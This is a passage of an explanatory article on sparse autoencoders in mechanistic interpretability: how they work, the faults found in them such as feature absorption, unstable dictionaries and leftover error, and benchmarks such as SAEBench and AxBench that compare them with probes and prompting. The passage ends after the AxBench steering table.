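# How the 2025 negative results on sparse autoencoders changed interpretability research

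## What sparse autoencoders are and why the field invested in them, 2023 to 2024

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a neural network computes its outputs by breaking the network into parts that people can understand one at a time. In 2023 and 2024 the field put much of its effort into one tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is an auxiliary network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model to split that activity into many parts, only a few of which are active at once. The AI developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all built very large ones. In early 2025, several studies compared SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks. The simpler methods mostly did better, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team publicly lowered the priority of its SAE research. These results mattered largely because researchers had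 until then judged SAEs almost entirely by other standards.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer reads from and adds to a running sum of activations called the residual stream. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the residual stream as a direct path from the model's input to its output. In Pythia-70M, a very small open model, it has 512 numbers per token.

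A single number, or a single neuron in a layer, usually does not stand for just one thing. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such "polysemantic" neurons are common. Neurons in another small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average, according to the essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. A researcher who sees such a neuron activate learns very little about what the model is doing.

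The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis. It assumes that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, so that moving an activation along the direction means more of the concept. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly so. According to the hypothesis, models use these nearly perpendicular directions to store more concepts than they have dimensions, so each neuron helps represent many concepts.

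In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced this effect in a small network trained to compress five numbers, each standing for a concept, into two dimensions and then recover them. When the concepts were active most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the concepts were rarely active, it stored extra ones in overlapping directions. With this overlap, activating one concept makes its neighbours look faintly active. But rare concepts are seldom active at the same time, and the network can remove the faint activity by subtracting a small amount from every output and setting negative results to zero. The paper demonstrated this in toy networks, and it is an inference that large language models do the same.

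Bricken and colleagues spent considerable time trying to train models without superposition, but gave up because training can favor neurons that respond to more than one context. In a simple example, a model has a single on-off neuron and must predict the next word in four equally common contexts, A to D, each with a different correct answer. If the neuron fires only on A, the model gets A right and must guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7. The researchers therefore left the model as it was and looked for a way to untangle its activations after training.

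### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list f, with one number for each unit, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from f:

f = ReLU(E x + b)

x̂ = D f + c

E and D are tables of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets (biases), and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each unit is called a latent and has its own column in D, which is its direction in activation space. Together, these directions form the dictionary. Many papers call latents "features", but *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) uses "latents" to distinguish the units an SAE has learned from the concepts a model is thought to hold. This distinction matters for the later results. Ideally the two match, as in the example on Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* web page, where the phrase "I like cats" activates a latent that detects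 words related to cats.

Nobody tells the SAE which concepts to look for. It learns by minimising a loss with two terms, which Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, write as

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' absolute values, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets how much weight sparsity gets relative to accuracy.

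To illustrate both terms, suppose the activation is x = (3, 4) and the SAE has four latents whose encoder weights equal their directions. Each latent's "match" is the activation multiplied by the latent's direction, entry by entry, and summed.

| Latent | Direction | Match with x | Bias | Value after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
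| D | (0, −1) | −4 | 0 | 0 |

Only C is active, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), which matches the activation exactly. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Setting A to 3 and B to 4 also gives an exact match, but the penalty is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. Since the reconstruction error is zero in both cases, the sparsity term makes the solution with a single latent the better one. The loss would still be lower for C if the text contained two independent concepts, A and B, that happened to occur together, a problem researchers had already seen in toy models.

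The L1 penalty also makes active latents take values that are slightly too low, a bias known as shrinkage. In the example, if C's value drops from 5 to 4.95, the squared error rises to 0.0025 but the penalty falls to 0.495, so the total falls from 0.5 to 0.4975. Later designs avoid shrinkage by limiting how many latents are active without penalising their size. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) keep only the k largest latents on each token. Lieberum and colleagues give each latent its own threshold, below which its value becomes zero, and penalise the number of latents that remain. The average of that number, called L0, is the usual measure of sparsity.

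Bricken and colleagues tried several statistical methods that are stronger than SAEs at finding sparse dictionaries. They chose the SAE partly because it scales to billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger method might recover information from the activations that the model itself cannot use, whereas an SAE's encoder is about as powerful as an ordinary layer of the model.

### Probes, steering and prompts

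Simple methods that predate SAEs can also find a concept in a model or change what the model does. The disputes of 2025 were mostly about whether SAEs beat these methods.

To build a linear probe, a researcher collects texts that do and do not contain some concept, runs the model on them, and saves the activations. The researcher then fits a linear classifier, which has a threshold and one weight for each number in the activation. The probe classifies a new activation as positive if the weighted sum of its numbers exceeds the threshold. It can use any information in the activation that a linear rule can extract, but someone must think of each concept in advance and label examples of it.

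To build a sparse SAE probe, the researcher passes the same labelled activations through the SAE's encoder, picks the few latents (k of them) that best separate the two classes, and fits the classifier on those alone. In the simplest version, k is one. Jørgensen and Hansen, who describe an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels, build classifiers from single latents. They measure the share of a text's tokens on which the latent is active and predict the label when that share passes a cut-off. If the dictionary has a clean latent for the concept, a handful of latents should be enough, and a person can see what the classifier relies on. Otherwise, the probe can only use whatever information the SAE kept.

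Steering means changing a model's output by editing its activations. Without an SAE, a common method is to take the average activation on texts with a concept, subtract the average on texts without it, and add the resulting vector to the model's activations as it writes. With an SAE, the researcher encodes the activation, sets one latent to a chosen value, decodes, and adds back the reconstruction error to preserve what the SAE failed to capture. In the example above, setting C to 10 would move the activation from (3, 4) to (6, 8).

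Prompting needs no access to the model's internals. Jørgensen and Hansen use a version in which a second model writes an instruction, such as to always work baseball into the answer, and puts it before the request. They note that the comparison can seem unfair to SAEs, because developers train these models to follow instructions. For most practical purposes, that is also why the comparison is worth making, since anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour can already prompt it with almost no effort.

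### From a one-layer model to Claude and Gemma

Two papers from autumn 2023 started the boom in SAE research. In one, Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on two small Pythia models and found that the latents were easier to describe than single neurons, random directions, or directions found by principal or independent component analysis. The advantage shrank in later layers and nearly vanished in the last. They also studied sentences like one in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives something to the other person. They needed to edit fewer SAE latents than principal components to make the model answer as if the sentence had named someone else.

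Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on 8 billion activations from a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons, splitting the activations into 4,096 latents. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. No single neuron behaved similarly. When the researchers set the latent to its maximum, the model continued a list of numbers with Arabic characters. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a very similar latent, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two.

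Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of "true features" which a sparse autoencoder (SAE) of unlimited size would return, and that smaller dictionaries give a coarser summary of the same set. They took no position on whether models are fundamentally composed of features. But if the conjecture held, a big enough SAE would amount to a complete list of the concepts in a model. Anthropic, announcing *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), described a path to breaking down complex networks into parts people can understand. Lieberum and colleagues hoped to see SAEs used to fix hallucinations, explain unexpected behaviour, and prevent deception by autonomous AI agents. With a complete list, one could in principle look up whether a model was deceiving its user without having guessed beforehand what the deception would look like, which is not possible with a labelled dataset.

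It was not yet clear whether the method would work on a large model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, in its first progress update of 2024, named scaling SAEs and doing basic science on them as its two main goals. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which reported results from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

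A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, though the SAE was trained only on text. Claude began to describe itself as the bridge when that latent was set to ten times its normal maximum. Another latent responded to many kinds of bugs in code. Turning it up on correct code made the model produce a false error message, and turning it down on faulty code made the model print the output a working program would have given. Other latents concerned deception, flattery, bias and biological weapons, but Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into their existence, since a model can represent lying without itself lying.

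"Scaling Monosemanticity" also gave the first realistic estimate of what it would take to find all of a model's features. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept got its own latent depended closely on how often it appeared in the training text. The paper estimates that an SAE would need roughly a billion working latents to capture a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the latents never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. According to the paper, the SAEs had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than the model contains, and finding the rest, in every layer, would take much more computing power than training Claude had.

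Gao and colleagues at OpenAI followed within weeks with an SAE of 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. Few researchers outside the large companies could afford to train SAEs on modern models, and the biggest SAEs were for models that outsiders could not inspect. In August 2024 Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free set of more than 400 SAEs for the open model Gemma 2. It covered every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions and some layers of the 27-billion one. Counting variants with different levels of sparsity, there were over 2,000 SAEs. The main set had more than 30 million latents, many of them probably overlapping. The project used over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, and stored about 20 pebibytes (some 20 million gigabytes) of activations. Google DeepMind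 later extended the idea to Gemma 3 with Gemma Scope 2. Much of the research that followed used these free SAEs, including some of the work most damaging to the case for SAEs. By October 2026 Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) could survey 138 studies of SAEs on language in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*.

### How researchers measured progress

Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric to judge whether an SAE was working, like the error on unseen data used in most of machine learning, but found none satisfactory. Researchers used two kinds of measurement instead.

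Researchers judged SAEs partly by the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. They trained SAEs at several settings of λ, the weight on the sparsity penalty, and plotted reconstruction error against L0, the average number of active latents. A new design counted as progress if it gave less error at the same L0. Because a small error can affect a model more than a large one, they also replaced the real activation with the reconstruction while the model ran and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. On a version of this test, the 4,096 latents of Bricken and colleagues recovered 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction, where 0% means deleting the layer and 100% means leaving it intact.

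The other measure was whether people, or language models standing in for them, could say what a latent responds to. In the automated version, a language model reads pieces of text on which the latent is active and writes a short description. A model then uses only that description to predict how active the latent will be on new text, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. For the first five latents in one of their dictionaries, Cunningham and colleagues report scores from −0.11, for "actions performed by a subject or object", to 0.57, for one that responds mainly to the number 5. In Bricken and colleagues' human evaluation, where a score above 8 counted as quite interpretable, the median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 means that the judge could not form a hypothesis.

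These findings about latents and neurons are real, but they give little evidence of whether SAEs are useful in practice. An SAE with no sparsity penalty and enough latents could copy every activation exactly and explain nothing, so low error matters only in combination with sparsity, and nobody knows how to weigh one against the other. Under the heading "Inability to Evaluate", Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that their loss was only a proxy for interpretability and that they could not tell whether they had struck the balance well. A concept that matters for safety but rarely appears also adds almost nothing to the average error, so an SAE can lose it and still score well. The missing London boroughs suggest how easily a concept can fail to get its own latent, though the SAE may still convey some of the information through combinations of other latents.

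The description scores have a different weakness. A latent can score well because it is predictable from an English sentence, even if it plays no part in how the model computes. Google DeepMind's team considered the scores useful in 2024 but warned of systematic biases. Bricken and colleagues had trained an SAE on a copy of their model with its weights shuffled at random. Judging by eye, they could make little sense of its latents, apart from those for single tokens, and concluded that the real model's latents reflected something it had learned. Automated scores were worse at telling trained models from random ones, according to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (January 2025). Lamsiyah and colleagues describe the finding more narrowly, as similar average scores in several of the settings tested. Even so, a high score cannot by itself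 show that an SAE has found something the model learned.

Most of the early evidence concerned specificity, meaning that the concept is usually present when a latent is active. Catching dangerous requests also requires sensitivity, meaning that the latent is usually active when the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues found this harder to measure, and for the bridge latent they reported only a basic check on the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article in various languages.

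Most importantly, hardly any of these measurements compared SAEs with the methods people would otherwise use for practical tasks. Beating neurons or principal components on ease of description shows that an SAE is a better way to label the parts of a model, but not that a company should use one instead of a linear probe to detect harmful requests. Templeton and colleagues made a small comparison with crude probes, built from the handful of examples they had used to find each latent. They could not interpret any of the probe directions, and most of them failed to steer the model as expected. But a handful of examples is the setting least favourable to a probe, and Templeton and colleagues wrote that it "remains to be seen whether this is a compelling advantage in practice." In August 2024, Lieberum and colleagues listed open problems for users of Gemma Scope, including whether SAEs find the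 "true" concepts in a model and whether they could improve performance on real-world tasks "compared to fair baselines".

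## Faults found in the dictionaries, 2024 to early 2025

Other researchers began testing the dictionaries within weeks of Gemma Scope's release, and several used its SAEs. Between September 2024 and March 2025, they found faults that neither reconstruction error nor description scores had revealed.

### A spelling latent that misses a word

The clearest fault appeared in a spelling task. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) gave the open model Gemma 2 2B a few examples and had it name the first letter of a word. The task suits a test of SAEs because the correct answer is always known. For each letter, the researchers trained a linear probe on the model's activations and compared it with the SAE latent whose direction was closest to the probe's.

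No SAE in Gemma Scope matched the probes. One SAE at layer 3, with about 16,000 latents, had a latent that appeared to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that were right with the share of S words it found, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not activate on the word "short", which the probe classified correctly and the model could spell. A latent for the word "short" itself activated instead.

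Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, and the sparsity term in the loss explains it. Suppose "starts with S" is the direction (1, 0) and everything else about the word "short" is the direction (0, 1). A word like "sun" then has the activation (1, 0), leaving aside its other properties, and "short" has (1, 1). Two different dictionaries can rebuild both words exactly:

| Dictionary | Direction of the "short" latent | Active on "sun" | Active on "short" | L1 penalty on "short" |
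|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per concept | (0, 1) | S = 1 | S = 1, short = 1 | 2λ |
| With absorption | (0.71, 0.71) | S = 1 | short = 1.41 | 1.41λ |

Absorption gives a lower loss on "short" and no higher a loss on "sun", so training favours it. It is also easy to implement in the encoder. If the S latent has encoder weights of (1, −1), its value is 1 on "sun" and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". Chanin and colleagues saw the same pattern in a toy SAE trained on four known concepts. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, the latent for the broader concept switched off wherever the narrower one was present. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in such a hierarchy, so longer training should not remove it.

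In the real model, the "short" latent pointed only slightly along the probe's direction. Its cosine similarity with the probe was 0.12 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular), about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Setting it to zero damaged the model's spelling of the word far more than zeroing any other latent did. The damage disappeared when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the latent, which is good evidence that the model was using that component to identify the first letter.

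Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including those they trained on two other small models, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The measured rates are probably too low, because the test counts a case only if the main latents are completely off and a single other latent dominates. A deception latent with similar gaps would be unreliable for monitoring, since nobody would know in advance which cases it missed. Spelling may be close to a worst case, though, because a given word always starts with the same letter, and few concepts that matter for safety form such a strict hierarchy.

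*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) proposed the best-known repair. Its SAE for Gemma 2 2B has 65,536 latents in five nested groups, and each group must rebuild the activation on its own. The smallest group is the first 2,048 latents, and the next is the first 6,144. In the example above, suppose the S latent is in the smallest group and the "short" latent is not. On "short", that group's squared error is 1 if the S latent stays on and 2 if it switches off, because the group then rebuilds nothing. The nested losses therefore favor keeping the general latent active.

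With an average of 40 active latents, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an otherwise similar SAE. The drawbacks were modest, with reconstruction explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72% and training taking about 50% longer. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE's latent for female words stopped responding to "Lily" once the dictionary was large enough to give that name its own latent. A much larger Matryoshka SAE kept a latent for female names that still responded to "Lily".

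Later work mostly treats nesting as a partial fix. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting does not guarantee that the same useful latents will reappear in another training run or at another level of sparsity. *Tree SAE* (2026) proposes another hierarchical design and measures absorption with the same first-letter task, so claims of progress on absorption still rely heavily on spelling tasks.

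### Dictionaries that do not converge

Absorption is a variant of feature splitting, in which a concept with one latent in a small SAE has several in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues had noticed splitting in 2023. Chanin and colleagues tested for it by adding latents to a sparse probe one at a time and counting a split when another latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. They found separate latents for capital and lowercase L, for example, but did not consider this sort of split a problem, since both latents are easy to recognise. Splitting becomes a problem when the general concept has no latent of its own. An SAE may have latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation, even if punctuation is the category the model uses. Matryoshka SAEs reduced splitting as well as absorption, needing one latent per first letter on average where the comparison SAE needed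 three. Splitting also affects transcoders, and it later became a point of comparison with methods that break up a model's weights.

Sparsity can also push an SAE to merge concepts. An SAE can represent three colours and three shapes with six latents, but then every coloured shape activates two of them. If it instead has nine latents, one for each combination, a blue square activates only one. A larger dictionary can therefore be sparser while matching the model's concepts less closely.

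Bricken and colleagues conjectured that ever larger SAEs would approach a set of "true features". In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argued that such a set would need to be unique, complete, and made of parts that do not break down further. They tested completeness by moving latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. A latent that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller SAE had missed, while one that made it worse was similar to something the smaller SAE already had. In one pair of SAEs for GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019, 657 of the larger SAE's 1,536 latents had no close counterpart among the smaller one's 768. So the smaller SAE missed some concepts entirely, as well as representing others too broadly.

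To see whether latents break down further, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" used 2,304 latents to rebuild 49,152 directions, with about four latents for each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The experiment shows that many latents have recognisable parts, though these may not make up the whole latent. Leask and colleagues did not test dictionaries as large as the ones for Claude.

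The latents an SAE learns depend partly on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only those weights. They matched the latents of each pair one to one and counted a match as shared if both the encoder and the decoder weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of latents were shared in an SAE with about 33,000 latents for the small model Pythia-160M, and 30% in one with 131,000 latents for Meta's Llama 3 8B. Even across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in that SAE alone.

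The unshared latents got lower description scores on average, but many had clear meanings, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Any single run therefore misses concepts that another run would have found. Longer training increased the overlap between runs, but larger dictionaries reduced it, even though the method was expected to converge with size.

The older SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than the newer ones that keep the k largest latents. Earlier studies had found more than 90% overlap between small SAEs of the older type on GPT-2. Using the older type therefore partly fixes the instability, but makes reconstruction worse. Anyone checking stability also has to train new SAEs, because Google DeepMind used the same random seed for all of Gemma Scope. The problem was still open in 2026, when *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*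 argued that an SAE's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible latents.

The share of concepts an SAE recovers also depends on how many latents are active at a time. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data with 128 known concepts, in which an SAE recovered 98.4% of them with 20 active latents and only 23.4% with 50. Researchers don't have a full list of the concepts in a language model, which they would need to choose the right number of active latents.

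### Random networks and random dictionaries

The doubts about description scores came largely from *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which compared SAEs for trained Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with SAEs for copies that had random weights. The researchers scored descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE, and for the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance in a control where each token got a new random embedding every time it appeared. The gap between trained and random networks was larger in the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' success in telling the two apart in a one-layer model.

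One possible reason is that text already consists of many things that each occur rarely, and a random network preserves much of this structure. But the latents in the random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in the trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The description scores did not reflect this difference. The proposed remedy was to run random controls routinely and to measure how abstract the latents are.

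*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with baseline SAEs in which some components, such as the directions of the latents, kept random values. The baselines nearly matched the fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly exceeded them on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). This is more damaging than the result for random networks, because it extends to tests of what latents can do. If a partly random dictionary scores nearly as well, a good score on these tests is weak evidence that training found the right directions.

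### Error that remains in larger SAEs

The dictionary also never reconstructs the whole activation. Gao and colleagues plotted reconstruction error against SAE size and found that the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Engels, Smith and Tegmark examined the remaining error in about 247,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024).

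A linear probe on the original activation explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the size of the SAE's error. A linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the error vector itself, and about half in a typical case. The error might have been harder to predict if it consisted of rare concepts that the SAE had not yet learned. Larger SAEs also did poorly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

In the middle layers, the part of the error that a linear map could not predict stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew, as long as the number of active latents stayed the same. A new SAE trained on this part reconstructed it poorly and had less interpretable latents, so this part probably contains fewer ordinary concepts that the original SAEs missed. It still worsened the model's next-token prediction in proportion to its size. The claim that it would persist in much larger SAEs is an extrapolation.

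Engels and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the unpredictable part. Searching for better latent values on each activation, instead of using the encoder's quick estimate, reduced it only slightly. Predicting it from the outputs of SAEs in earlier layers helped more. Work on better encoders continued into 2026, but Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that a closer approximation to the best sparse code does not necessarily bring the latents closer to the intended concepts. The lost information also matters in practice, as Google DeepMind found when it tested probes on SAE reconstructions.

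### Two early tests on practical tasks

These findings did not settle whether SAEs were useful. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to use SAEs to remove dangerous biological knowledge from two small Gemma models. They tested for this knowledge with a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions, keeping only those that a model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options. For one model, that left 172 questions.

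The first test of whether a model could be made to forget used a latent for evolution and natural selection, and a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Setting the latent to zero wherever it was active did nothing. Setting it to about −20 made the model choose a wrong answer with more than 99% confidence, which is an odd form of forgetting, but it had hardly any effect on ordinary text.

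Removing many topics at once was harder. The researchers chose latents that were often active on biological weapons text and rarely on Wikipedia, and set 10, 20 or 50 of them to negative values. The baseline was Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which retrains some of the model's weights to disrupt activations on dangerous text. The two methods could remove similar amounts of knowledge, but the SAE edits did more damage to answers about unrelated subjects such as history and geography, and less to the prediction of ordinary web text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that SAEs or the way of editing them would have to improve a good deal. RMU is also an imperfect baseline, since one model retrained with it answered "A" to 62% of the questions. By March 2025, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) had followed up on this work and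 claimed that the approach could work.

The best early result for SAEs came from *Sieve* (December 2024), a study by Karvonen, Pai and colleagues published by the company Tilde Research. The software company Benchify was using a language model to write fuzz tests, which check programs by feeding them many varied inputs. It wanted the tests to avoid regular expressions, a compact notation for patterns in text, but the model kept using them. Benchify had apparently already tried better prompts and a second model that rewrote the answers. The researchers used SAE latents to detect regular expressions and steer the model away from them, which worked better than steering with directions from probes trained on examples they had put together.

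Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Sam Marks's Shortform* that, if true, this was the first known use of SAEs on a "found-in-the-wild problem". The case was favourable to SAEs because there was little labelled data and the behaviour was easy to recognise. Benchify did not put the method into production because it prioritised other parts of its product. Arthur Conmy, one of Farrell's co-authors, suggested an alternative without an SAE, which was to check the output every hundred tokens or so and, if a regular expression had appeared, go back and insert a comment telling the model not to use one.

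### SAEBench

Individual case studies had given conflicting results. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combined eight measurements into one benchmark and applied it to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Two were the familiar scores for reconstruction and description. Others came from the studies above, including absorption and a version of Farrell and colleagues' unlearning test. The benchmark also includes sparse probing and a test of whether an edit can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

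Another test starts with a classifier that is meant to recognise professions but has also learned to use gender, because the training data linked the two. The researchers find the latents most related to gender, set about 20 of them to zero, and measure how much better the classifier recognises professions. The edit works well only if a small group of latents holds all the gender information and little else.

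Dictionaries with better reconstruction sometimes did worse on other measures. As most designs grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, their reconstruction and description scores improved, but absorption and the separation of gender from profession got worse. Matryoshka SAEs were the main exception, with slightly worse reconstruction but the best results on five of the eight measures at typical levels of sparsity. Their advantage in separating gender from profession did not appear in Pythia-160M, perhaps because a model that small represents such concepts poorly.

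The benchmark's probing scores barely separated the designs, and its unlearning test had only one set of questions that Gemma 2 2B could answer well enough. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, objected more broadly that averaging over latents gives each the same weight, though a few account for much of the activity. Across hundreds of SAEs, the ten most frequently active latents supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and over 30% in some. The most dominant latents were also less interpretable and more redundant than the rest, so an SAE can have a good average score even when its most heavily used latents are its worst.

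### What the faults mean for using SAEs

These faults most weaken the hope of a complete list of a model's concepts. If absorption leaves unpredictable holes in a latent's coverage, an inactive latent does not prove that its concept is absent, and if another random seed gives different latents, the lack of a latent for a concept does not prove it either. An auditor therefore could not rule out deception by checking that no deception latent was active. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, criticised SAEs on similar grounds. It also objected that an SAE breaks up a model's activations, while the computation is in its weights, so even a perfect dictionary would not explain how the model gets from one concept to the next.

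Many uses require much less. Stopping a model from writing regular expressions takes a few good latents, whether or not another seed would have found different ones. An absorbed concept is usually still present in the other latents, so a classifier that uses several of them can detect it. Paulo and Belrose therefore recommend treating an SAE as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and Leask and colleagues advise trying several sizes and keeping whichever suits the task.

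How useful SAEs are depends on how they compare with other methods, but most of the studies of their faults compared them only with other SAEs. SAEBench, too, mainly ranks SAEs against each other. Karvonen and colleagues reported that simpler baselines outperformed SAEs on several of its tasks, but put the details in an appendix.

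## Steering compared with prompting: AxBench, January 2025, and the replies

In January 2025, researchers mostly at Stanford University published *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a large benchmark comparing SAEs with the methods people already used to control language models. It tests how well each method can steer a model to bring a given concept into its answers, and how well it can detect whether a text contains the concept. SAEs did badly at both tasks, and plain prompting was the best way to steer. Later papers argued that the benchmark had used the wrong latents or bad labels, and some raised SAEs' scores considerably.

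### How AxBench works

Wu and colleagues took their concepts from Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE latents, which has automatically generated labels for the latents in Gemma Scope. They used 500 labels for each of four layers, two each in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. This gave SAEs an advantage, because every concept was the label of an existing latent.

Most of the other methods had to learn each concept from examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples by answering random instructions in a way that worked in the concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The negative examples were the Gemma model's answers to random instructions. Each concept had 144 training examples, half of them positive, which together cost less than a cent. The test set for detection also included harder negatives, which used a word related to the concept in a different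 sense. For example, a negative for a concept about bridges might discuss the card game.

The simplest method that learned from these examples was difference-in-means, the common way to make a steering vector by subtracting one average activation from another. To detect a concept, the researchers measured how far each token's activation extends along that vector and took the highest value in the text. They also trained linear probes and their own new method, ReFT-r1, which learns one direction that must both detect the concept and make the positive examples more likely when added to the activations.

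The two main kinds of fine-tuning were LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, and LoReFT, which trains a small edit to the activations. For prompting, a second model wrote an instruction to include the concept. For SAEs, Wu and colleagues took the latent that the label belonged to and used its encoder to detect the concept and its direction to steer. In a variant called SAE-A, they ignored the latents' labels and chose the latent that best separated the positive training examples from the negative ones.

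In the steering test, a language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it incorporated the concept (C), whether it related to the instruction (I), and whether it was fluent (F). The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 have a harmonic mean of 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2, a little less than their ordinary average of 1.33. If any rating is zero, the score is zero. Jørgensen and Hansen, who later ran the same test, give typical examples. With a latent for China turned up, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, by describing Beijing. The answer was rated 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for the instruction, so it scored 0. With a latent for alcohol turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added a warning about excessive drinking. That answer scored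 1.5.

The results of every activation method depend on the steering strength, since too little leaves the concept out and too much ruins the text. For each concept, Wu and colleagues sampled ten instructions, used five to find the best strength, and scored the method on the other five.

### The results

The steering scores for Gemma 2 9B were as follows:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
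| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, latent chosen by label | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE-A, latent chosen with examples | 0.186 | 0.143 |

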